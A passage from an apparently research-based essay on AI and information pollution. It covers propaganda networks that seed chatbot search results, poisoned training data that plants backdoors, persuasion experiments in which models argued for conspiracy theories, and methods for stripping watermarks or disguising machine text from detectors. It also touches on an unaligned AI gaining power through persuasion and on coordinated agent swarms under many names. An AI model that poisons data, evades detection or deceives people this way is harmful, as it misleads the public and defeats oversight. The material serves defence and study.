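The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked only about stories the network had promoted. Alyukov and colleagues mixed general questions, such as whether the US has biological laboratories in Ukraine, with specific ones about NATO facilities in particular Ukrainian towns, as they explain in Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*. Suppose a chatbot repeats falsehoods in 33% of answers about obscure stories but 2% of answers about well-covered ones. It would score 33% in an audit of only obscure stories and about 5% if one question in ten was obscure.

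The audits also covered different chatbots at different times. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each chatbot, as Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* notes, so outsiders cannot check whether a few weak chatbots account for most of the 33%. NewsGuard also published only a few of its questions.

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects on which little reliable text exists, rather than successful grooming. They argue that if the network had shaped chatbots' answers in general, references to it should appear in response to general questions as well as narrow ones. This is good evidence that the network has not changed what chatbots say about the war overall.

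But a data void and deliberate manipulation can both play a part. A void may let a false story into an answer by accident, and a propagandist can also look for voids and fill them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that surface Russian state media, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. Lawfare also distinguishes falsehoods that end up in AI answers after spreading through fringe sites from direct attempts to corrupt the systems.

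The 5% figure is probably the better guide for most users, who ask mostly about well-covered subjects, but the 33% figure is more relevant to what a small polluter can do, because a polluter can choose obscure subjects. Neither audit can show how much the network contributed, since the same claims circulate on the sites the network copies. To measure that, researchers would have to compare a chatbot's answers with and without the network's pages in its search results.

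Work from 2026 suggests that propaganda still gets into chatbots' answers, but it does not settle the disagreement over how often. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, which many developers use as a source of training text, and signs that models had absorbed some of them. It describes this evidence as early. Developers may filter out pages from the archive, and the pages they keep may have no noticeable effect. In July, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews that researchers had found chatbots, including Google's Gemini, citing pro-Russian propaganda from an outlet under EU sanctions, such as the claim that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products.

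### Speed, persistence and repair

Planted text can affect answers much faster through retrieval than through training. A page can affect answers as soon as a search engine has indexed it, so a polluter can respond to the day's news. Text planted for training has no effect until somebody archives it and a developer trains a new model on it, which usually takes months. NewsGuard believes the Pravda network is targeting retrieval. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard describing the target as chatbots' "retrieved data" on "topics in the news".

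A retrieved page affects answers only while it ranks highly, whereas a behaviour planted during training remains until further training weakens it. Graf's experiments suggest that ordinary tuning can remove most of a planted opinion, but backdoors seem more durable. Deleting the original page doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it. Copies may also remain in web archives and enter the next model's training data.

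Retrieval is easier to repair because a chatbot's citations usually let auditors trace a false claim to a website. The operator can then block that site for every user without retraining the model. However, a network with 150 domains can open more, and citations can mislead. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "legitimacy laundering" for cases where retrieved documents lend authority to a claim they do not support. They recommend showing users the exact passages behind an answer, along with any sources that disagree.

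A developer who suspects a backdoor can easily miss it in standard tests, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The 250 documents that created the backdoor may also be hidden among hundreds of millions of others. More training on clean text may weaken it, but the developer cannot easily check whether it is gone without knowing the trigger.

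## Can honest parties cancel the damage by answering it?

Honest people gain nothing by copying a polluter's invented reviews, but they can answer false or manipulative content with true content, which is called counter-speech. If counter-speech cancelled the damage, people with 99% of the world's resources could easily counter a polluter with 1% by publishing more, and a version of the strategy-stealing assumption would hold for information too.

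Adding more honest reports helps less than one might expect. In the earlier example of diluted evidence, where half of all reports are planted, each report multiplies the odds by 1.7. Doubling the number of honest reports raises that factor to only 2.3, compared with 9 when no reports are planted. Replies that directly address the false claim may do better.

### Are some claims easier to sell?

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) lists asymmetric persuasion as one way the assumption might fail, a point he credits to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety. It may be easier to persuade people of some values or claims than of others. Suppose "eat whatever you like" is a more persuasive message than "eat less sugar". The sugar campaigners can hire equally good writers and buy the same advertisements, but they can't copy the other side's advantage without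 giving up their own message.

In the discussion below the post, Dai adds that people may not understand an AI's subtler strategies, and so could not copy them. In the same discussion, Christiano worries that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. An AI that held a small share of the world could then gain a large one through persuasion.

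In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is better at spreading false beliefs than at correcting them. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory with a language model instructed to argue either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories in the first three experiments were false, according to an automated fact-check.

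| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Share of its claims that were false when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
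| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

When the models were allowed to lie, most were about as good at raising belief in the theories as at lowering it. GPT-5.2 was the exception. It usually refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points even when it was told to increase belief. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its power to mislead by about two-thirds, but a polluter running its own model has no reason to give that instruction.

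Falsehood therefore had no general advantage in these conversations. Truth even produced more large shifts, with 16% of people moving by 40 points or more when GPT-4o without safeguards argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. But the participants had picked the theories, whereas a polluter can look for the most persuasive falsehood and honest people have to defend whatever is true. The experiments also tested factual claims, so they provide little evidence on whether some values spread more easily than others.

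*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes language models persuasive by having 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Most participants talked to a model that was trying to change their minds. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques borrowed from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

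The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. In one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was told to supply facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points and make inaccurate claims about 30% of the time, against an average of 16%.

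However, the false claims seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on the number of relevant claims, true or false. Honest people can make many relevant claims too, if enough relevant facts exist.

Honest parties would probably need AI to do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary online workers, top performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. Small actors can get this ability too. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o.

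### Checking takes longer than claiming

In Hackenburg's experiments, conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the most persuasive settings produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation. If a person needs ten minutes to check each claim, checking one such conversation takes nearly four hours. The polluter doesn't check its claims, and its model can hold thousands of conversations at once.

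AI has also made claims easier to check. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, far more than any newsroom could check by hand. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. This kind of checking helps with claims that reliable pages already cover, but does little for claims about events that nobody has reported. The model also relies on the same web that the polluter is contaminating.

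Readers rarely check for themselves. In Costello and Pelrine's experiments with the GPT-4o model without safeguards, people rated the strength of the arguments for conspiracy theories at 4.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the arguments against them. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more after a conversation that misled them than after one that corrected them.

Even a perfect check of every claim would miss some deception. When GPT-4o had to be accurate, it still raised people's belief in conspiracy theories by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Misleading people with true statements, as the tobacco companies did, is called paltering. To answer it, a fact-checker has to find and explain what is missing.

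### Correcting one false claim

The best evidence for counter-speech comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to describe it and their reasons for believing it. Some then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered those reasons, while a control group discussed something else. The conversations took about eight minutes.

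Belief, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had not faded two months later.

The team later ran two experiments with 2,193 people to find out why it works, changing one feature of the conversation at a time (*Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026).

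| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| First | Original version | 10.9 points |
| First | Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | The AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| First | The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | The AI tries to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Original version | 14.6 |
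| Second | One tailored message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, so some of the other changes may matter a little. The single message worked nearly as well as a conversation, which is encouraging for anyone who publishes corrections. But the AI wrote each message to answer one person's reasons, and a published article has to address everybody at once.

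The audience's trust helps somewhat. Pooling three experiments, Costello and colleagues found that the effect grew by 2.1 points for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, and was still 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. The 2024 study found larger effects in people who trusted institutions more. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues), a later study by a group that includes members of the same team, extends the finding to one of the oldest kinds of conspiracy theory. However, all these people had agreed to take part in a study and read the replies, while somebody who distrusts every official source may never open the correction.

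Corrections can also undo a belief that AI has just created. After GPT-4o without safeguards had raised people's belief by 13.6 points, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told them that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. The conditions were ideal because the correction came immediately, reached everyone who had been misled, and included an admission of the deception. A real polluter does not admit to deceiving people, and a fact-checker usually doesn't know who saw the false claim.

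People were also more careful about what they would post than about what they believed. In the last of these experiments, 1,272 people wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. The share willing to post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points when the AI argued against it, and rose by at most 9 points, which was not statistically significant, when the AI argued for it. This caution could slow the spread of a falsehood from person to person, but it would not hinder a polluter that does its own posting.

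Relying on AI for corrections may make people worse at spotting fake news on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake. An AI system's help raised their accuracy by 21%, but when they judged new items without help, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start. The study is small, so the size of the decline is uncertain. If the decline is real, these conversations correct the claim at hand but leave people more dependent on a chatbot, which planted pages can reach through its search results.

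### Is anybody reading?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown because demand and attention, rather than supply, limit how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already plentiful and free before language models, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small, very active group did most of the reading, often because they distrusted institutions or were strong partisans. If they are right, another million false articles would mostly go unread.

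AI can also improve reliable news. People see far more reliable news than misinformation, so Simon, Altay and Mercier calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation. They caution that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with many competing news outlets.

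Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, revisited the argument after the 2024 elections and concluded that AI had mattered much less than predicted, and less than politicians' own willingness to lie. *Don't Panic (Yet)* also reviews how hard mass persuasion is by any method. An analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had no average effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. Another study showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with very little effect. Dolezal and colleagues' finding that false claims had not measurably increased on the web is consistent with this conclusion, but their test was too weak to add much support.

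This is a good reason to doubt that more false text automatically means more false belief. It also suggests that the large effects in persuasion experiments will be smaller in ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues make this point about their own results, since they paid their participants and few people may choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot.

But limited attention also limits the reach of counter-speech. If a million extra false articles go unread, a million extra true ones probably will too. Having 99% of the resources therefore helps honest people less than it sounds, because they need to reach the particular readers who saw the falsehood.

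The demand argument is also weaker for data voids. A patient who looks up a rarely prescribed drug may find little besides misinformation, even though they weren't looking for it. A few reliable pages could do a great deal of good here, but it is hard to know where to put them, because the polluter needs to fill only one void and honest people would have to guess which one or fill them all.

A polluter might also go where people are already paying attention. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* of groups of AI agents that work together and adapt as they imitate human social life. Their warning is a forecast, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, still describes such swarms as plausible in the near future. OpenAI's agents on DseWiki coordinated on a public site, but they were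 not trying to persuade anyone.

Honest people could not fully copy a swarm even with better AI. A swarm would be persuasive partly because it makes one source look like hundreds of independent people, so readers count the same claim hundreds of times. To match that, honest people would have to invent supporters too, and getting caught would damage the trust their corrections depend on.

### When doubt is the goal

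Some polluters can succeed even if nobody believes them. A government that wants to hide a massacre may be content if people decide that nobody can know what happened. Replying with the truth works less well against this aim because the reply becomes one more claim in a confusing argument.

A party that doesn't mind ruining the debate also has a bargaining advantage. Dai illustrates this with a game in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Player A values winning at 3, a win for B at 2 and a loss for both at 0. Player B values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. If A presses, A has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise both players lose. If A passes, B has the same choices, and if both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

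B would press, because that gives B 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 rather than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So A can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing first, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering. A does best by surrendering, even though A could have pressed first. Flooding a public debate is like pressing the button if it helps the flooder but may leave nobody in the debate believing anything. People who value the debate have a reason not to flood it in return.

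Doubt can also protect liars, because people who know that evidence can be faked may dismiss real evidence. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured it in *The Liar's Dividend*, which reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals in which politicians had made offensive remarks. Some then saw a statement in which the politician falsely called the report misinformation.

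The false claim raised support for the politician against written reports by 0.17 standard deviations when it stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and by 0.21 when it attacked the politician's opponents. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary, and effects of this size are usually considered small.) In one experiment, the share of people who believed the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 36%. The claim had no significant effect against video in three of four tests. But the last of these tests was in November 2022, when convincing fake video was much harder to make, so people may be readier to doubt video now.

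It is less clear how much of this dividend comes from a polluted environment. A plain denial that did not mention misinformation worked nearly as well, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Schiff and colleagues note that liars may always have gained this much, or that even plain denials may work better now that people expect fakes. *Misinformation reloaded?* similarly argues that partisanship and trust in the accused matter more than the technology. A fact-check removed the benefit in one experiment, but that benefit was only 0.08 standard deviations.

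In court, a claim of fakery can help the defence even if it fails. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander before the International Criminal Court who faces a video of an unlawful order and says that someone cloned the voice. The claim "need not ultimately persuade the Chamber to have procedural value". Prosecutors may, for instance, have to spend months proving that the recording is genuine.

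General distrust is harder to answer than a false claim because it changes how people read the answer. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on a tweet about Sudan that contained an AI-generated recording. Most commenters distrusted the tweet, mainly because it clashed with their politics. Distrust of the source appeared in 37% of comments, and only 10.3% mentioned AI. These people were right to be suspicious, but the same habit would lead them to reject a genuine recording they disliked. Work reviewed in *Don't Panic (Yet)* also suggests that people more often err by doubting too much than by believing too much. Across 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants, people were good at telling true news from false, but they were too sceptical of true news.

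*Change My View*, by Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, explains how people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still move further apart. Suppose a health agency denies a rumour. A reader who thinks the agency is nine times as likely to deny a false rumour as a true one should divide the odds that the rumour is true by nine. A reader who thinks the agency would deny the rumour whether or not it was true should leave the odds unchanged, however many times the agency repeats the denial. A reader who thinks the agency is more likely to deny a true rumour than a false one should believe the rumour more. Freeborn and colleagues argue that persuasion then depends on first agreeing about such background assumptions, and they find support for this in 3,051 debates on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView.

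A polluter can make the agency's notices uninformative even to a reader who trusts the agency, by imitating it. If half of the notices in its name are forgeries that deny true rumours and confirm false ones, a notice that the reader cannot trace is no evidence either way. The agency can publish more notices, but the forger can too, so it would do more good to give readers a way to tell which notices are real.

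## Can part of the information environment be fenced off?

One response to pollution is to close off part of the information environment. If only a health agency can write to a channel, a forger who imitates the agency can't mislead readers who get its notices there. Hospitals and companies already run such channels for their staff.

Christiano considers this response in his list of ways the strategy-stealing assumption might fail, where he treats persuasion as a form of fragility. People could stay safe from a hostile persuader by talking only in extremely controlled settings, but they may be unwilling to live that way. A party with 1% of the world's resources could then influence people who were able to shut it out. Its influence would depend on how well looser, more tolerable restrictions worked.

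### Why text is harder to fence than land

People can carry false claims into a fenced-off part of the information environment. A hospital can block the open web on its computers, but its doctors read the web at home and talk to each other at work. Journalists quote outside sources, and translators bring in foreign ones. A language model trained on planted text can also introduce a false claim. By the time the claim arrives, it may be in a trusted colleague's own words, and anyone who inspects the text will find nothing suspicious about where it came from.

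Copying makes each leak more serious, because a single false story can reach everyone inside if members pass it on. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of planted items, and a polluter submits 1,000 versions of a story that the filter judges independently. The chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 5,000 versions, it is over 99%.

The same filter would still work very well against dilution, because planted items would make up a tiny share of what people read inside the fence. A fence can therefore keep a body of information generally reliable even if it can't keep out a particular story.

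### Text from before 2022

The simplest way to fence off part of the information environment is to preserve archives saved before machine-written text spread. Visokay and colleagues estimate that almost no web pages contained such text before 2022, so an archive saved before then is nearly free of it, and no AI system can add anything to a sealed copy. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, compare such archives to low-background steel. Makers of sensitive radiation detectors sought out steel made before 1945 because nuclear explosions had contaminated steel made later.

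The date has to come from whoever stored the copy, since a page's own date stamp is easy to change. Even a genuine stamp can mislead if the site's owner has since revised the page. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, left some web text from before 2022 out of their set of trustworthy human writing because it came with AI-written summaries added later. A copy that Common Crawl saved in 2019 doesn't include changes made after that.

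Text written before a cutoff date is also polluted, for example by the tobacco industry's misleading research, and it contains nothing about later events. Limiting a collection to such text is therefore more useful for training models than for informing people about the news.

Technology companies hold much of the best human writing. Burden and colleagues point out that providers of email, messaging and spelling checkers collected vast amounts of private writing before 2022, which newcomers can no longer obtain. They propose requiring holders of large clean archives to give others access for a reasonable fee. A trusted body, perhaps an international organisation, could keep the data, charge developers royalties for training on it, and pay some of the money to the main contributors. European competition law can already compel access, but the claimant has to show that the holder dominates its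 market, its refusal is abusive and nothing justifies it. Burden and colleagues expect few newcomers to try, because start-ups rarely plan around long lawsuits with large companies.

The case for such a right rests partly on the risk of model collapse, which developers can mostly avoid by keeping their old data. Newcomers have no old data of their own, but they can download Common Crawl's early snapshots for free. The right would therefore matter most for private archives, which also raise the hardest privacy questions.

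### Signatures and watermarks

A publisher can also prove where an item came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, maintains a standard for this, used mainly for images, audio and video. A camera or editing program attaches a record of what made the file and how it was changed. It computes a short fingerprint of the content and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody alters the content afterwards, it no longer matches the fingerprint.

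Signed records are easy to lose because a screenshot or a copied paragraph doesn't include them, so a missing record is weak evidence of forgery. The signing equipment can also fail. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image it had not taken. Even a valid signature shows only who vouched for an item, so propaganda can carry one too.

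Watermarking labels the machine-written text instead. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar et al., 2023) describes a common design. Before the model chooses each word, a secret rule sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list based on the preceding text, and the model favours green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a 200-word text by a person should contain about 100 green words, give or take 7. A text with 140 is almost certainly watermarked. Google's SynthID, which watermarks text from the company's Gemini chatbot, uses a related method in which candidate words compete and a secret key helps decide the winner.

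Sadasivan and colleagues attacked a green-list watermark by having another language model paraphrase the text several times. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of watermarked passages that the detector caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. They also showed that an attacker can learn the hidden pattern by querying the model many times, then write text that the detector wrongly attributes to the model. An attacker could therefore cause a filter that relies on the watermark to discard human writing.

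In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the text significantly worse. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a text is still good. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and can eventually turn one good text into almost any other.

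An attacker can remove a watermark by changing a few words, keeping the change if the text is no worse, and repeating. Watermarked texts must be a small fraction of all good texts, or the detector would often flag human writing by mistake. Enough random changes will therefore almost certainly produce a good text without the watermark. The meaning may change, but that doesn't matter to a spammer who can use any persuasive product review. Zhang and colleagues used this method to remove three watermarks from text by a small Llama model, with only a slight loss of quality.

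Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, found that neither assumption held well in practice. After hundreds of changes, language models could still identify in every case which of two original texts an altered one came from, so the changes had not taken the text far from its original. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human judgements. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or about 10% of the time when counting only cases where people confirmed that the text had kept its quality.

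The theorem still holds, but these experiments show that an attacker with 2025 tools often could not meet its conditions. Zhang and colleagues expected the conditions to become easier to meet as models improve. Paraphrasing whole passages had worked much better for Sadasivan's team, though against an older scheme and with a looser quality standard.

An AI actor with its own model doesn't need any of these attacks, because it can generate text without a watermark. Watermarks are more useful against accidental pollution, since most people who ask a chatbot to write a product page have no reason to remove one. Zhang and colleagues note that even a weak watermark, which survives only copying and light editing, can help developers keep machine-written text out of training data.

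### How well can a detector work?

AI-text detectors can be used without the writer's cooperation. Many rely on how predictable each word is. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) compared 200 human essays with 200 by GPT-4 Turbo and found that the human essays were less predictable on average and that their predictability varied more from passage to passage. A detector can be trained to recognize such differences, but it may do badly on text from new models or on unfamiliar kinds of writing.

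Sadasivan and colleagues derived a limit that applies to every possible detector. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. Imagine choosing the test that best separates the two. TV is the share of machine texts that pass this test minus the share of human texts that do. It is 0 if the two kinds of writing are identical and 1 if they never overlap. It follows directly that

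sensitivity ≤ false positive rate + TV

A common summary of a detector's performance is its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV between human and machine writing | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine-written text a detector can catch at a 1% false positive rate |
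|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 90% |

If TV is 0.2, no detector is much use on a single text. Even at 0.89, where human and machine writing overlap very little, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts must miss at least 10% of machine-written ones.

The mathematics is sound, but the pessimistic conclusion also requires TV to shrink as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues supported that prediction with artificial data and with GPT-2, whose larger versions produced text closer to human writing than its smaller ones did. By late 2026, ordinary machine-written text was far from the difficult range. Desai and colleagues tested detection on more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model working from a simple prompt, caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English human texts.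 Pangram also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts. One member of the team works for Pangram's maker, but these results agree with other tests. By the formula above, TV must have been at least about 0.97 on these texts.

Companies train chatbots to be helpful, and that training may leave a recognisable style. A model trained specifically to write like ordinary people could be much closer to the limit, so the prediction may still hold for a determined polluter.

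### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that investigators often have more than one text to judge, such as the many posts from a social media account. Small differences accumulate, so even if one post is nearly impossible to classify, a hundred may be easy. They proved that the number of texts needed grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI text, so halving the distance quadruples the number.

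Suppose 60% of an AI system's posts contain some habit, compared with 40% of a person's. The total variation distance (TV) for this habit is 0.2. A detector that looks at one post will be right 60% of the time. If it goes with the majority of 25 posts, it will be right about 85% of the time, and with 100 posts, about 97%. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey that sets out both results, notes that the original limit also ignores a text's length. Longer texts make detection easier, as more posts do.

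The calculation assumes that the posts are independent and that an investigator knows they come from one source. A polluter can hide the common source by using many names. OpenAI's agents used 3,700 names on DseWiki and averaged fewer than five posts per name. With five posts, the majority rule in this example is right only 68% of the time.

### Edited and disguised text

Detectors also do worse on text that people and machines wrote together. In a smaller test by Desai and colleagues, the six leading models detected 77% to 81% of texts in which an AI had written up or polished a person's ideas. Some of the misses matter little because the lightest edits changed only about 2% of the words.

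Using AI detectors more strictly to fence off AI text also flags more honest writers. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both had very low false positive rates for the label "AI", but GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the same two detectors correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts by recent models, though a detector that makes no errors on 200 texts could still have a true error rate of up to about 1.5%.

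AI detectors are weakest against deliberately disguised text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test of Undetectable AI, a commercial program that rewrites text to look human. After rewriting, the average score from Pangram, an AI detector, fell almost to zero for texts from 2023 to 2025. The correlation between how Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, ranked the texts fell from 0.74 to 0.19. The rewritten texts also used a narrower vocabulary, but spammers may accept that.

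The earlier calculation of diluted evidence shows roughly how much disguise matters. Suppose half of all reports are planted, with machines writing all the planted reports and people writing all the honest ones. Without a filter, each report multiplies the odds by 1.7. A detector that catches 97% of the planted reports cuts their share to about 3% and raises the factor to 7.2, close to the 9 of a clean environment. If disguise cuts the catch rate to 10%, as paraphrasing did for Sadasivan's watermark, planted reports still make up 47% of the total and the factor is only 1.8. Detectors can therefore filter out most text from polluters who don't try to hide, who probably produce most machine-written text today, but they offer little protection against a polluter who disguises its text.

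### Communities that admit only people

A community can check its members instead of their texts. Many Reddit forums did this informally after ChatGPT's release, when moderators introduced rules about machine-written posts. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024 were machine-written, compared with roughly 40% of news contributions on the publishing sites Medium and Quora. Moderation may explain part of the difference, but Reddit posts are also often short and personal, so people have less reason to use a chatbot and detectors have less text to analyze.

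Rules against undisclosed AI depend on the honesty of the people posting. The subreddit r/ChangeMyView has such a rule, but between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there. The moderators learned about it when the researchers told them.

Proof of personhood is a stricter version. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who has not applied before, then gives them a digital credential. A website can verify the credential without learning the holder's name. World, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, issues one after scanning a person's iris.

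Such a credential limits the number of accounts, and a swarm gets much of its strength from having many. An AI actor that wanted 3,700 names would need 3,700 people to lend or sell it theirs. The limit also makes Chakraborty's method more practical, because an actor with few accounts has to post many times from each. But the credential cannot show who wrote a post. A genuine member can paste in a chatbot's text, let an agent use the account, or sincerely repeat something false from outside.

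A fenced-off space may not keep its members anonymous, because their writing style can identify them even if the credential issuer hides their names. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 single comments by very active Reddit users, and it named the right account for 69% of them from the text alone.

### Editors who decide what stays

Wikipedia lets almost anyone write, and volunteer editors decide what stays. In August 2025, editors of the English-language edition began allowing rapid deletion of suspected machine-written articles. The German-language edition banned machine-written articles in February 2026, with the support of almost two-thirds of voters, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The English edition followed on 20 March. By then, "editors were being overwhelmed" by problems with language models, according to a statement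 quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the previous rule had banned only new articles written from scratch with AI. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited other pages. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the new rule, said that an AI agent could "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a human editor, even one using a language model.

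Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite content. Editors may still accept a model's suggestions for improving their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Separate rules allow machine translation from other language editions. The guideline also warns that style alone does not justify punishing an editor, because some people naturally write like a language model.

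Software helps enforce the rules. An edit filter has looked for possible machine-written text since December 2025, and a tool introduced in September 2026 warns editors who paste text that still contains a chatbot's hidden formatting data. Both will mostly catch careless people.

Wikipedia's older defence is to require that articles rest on published sources. An editor who finds that a citation doesn't support a claim can remove the claim without knowing whether a person or a machine made it up. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new editors, spot-checks their work, mainly to see whether the citations are real.

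However, the editors can check an article only against other sources, which may be polluted too. If a local newspaper prints a detail that a language model invented, an editor can cite it accurately and introduce the error without breaking the rule against machine-written text. The volunteers' time is also limited, and one reviewer complained in 2025 of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". The web's most central sites, which include Wikimedia's, have a lower share of machine-written text than the rest of the web. This is consistent with the idea that editing helps, but those sites also differ in many other ways.

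### China's national filter

China's internet filter, often called the Great Firewall, is the largest existing information border. Equipment on the country's links to the outside world blocks addresses, gives false answers when a computer looks up a banned site, and breaks connections that contain banned terms. Chinese platforms must also remove banned material.

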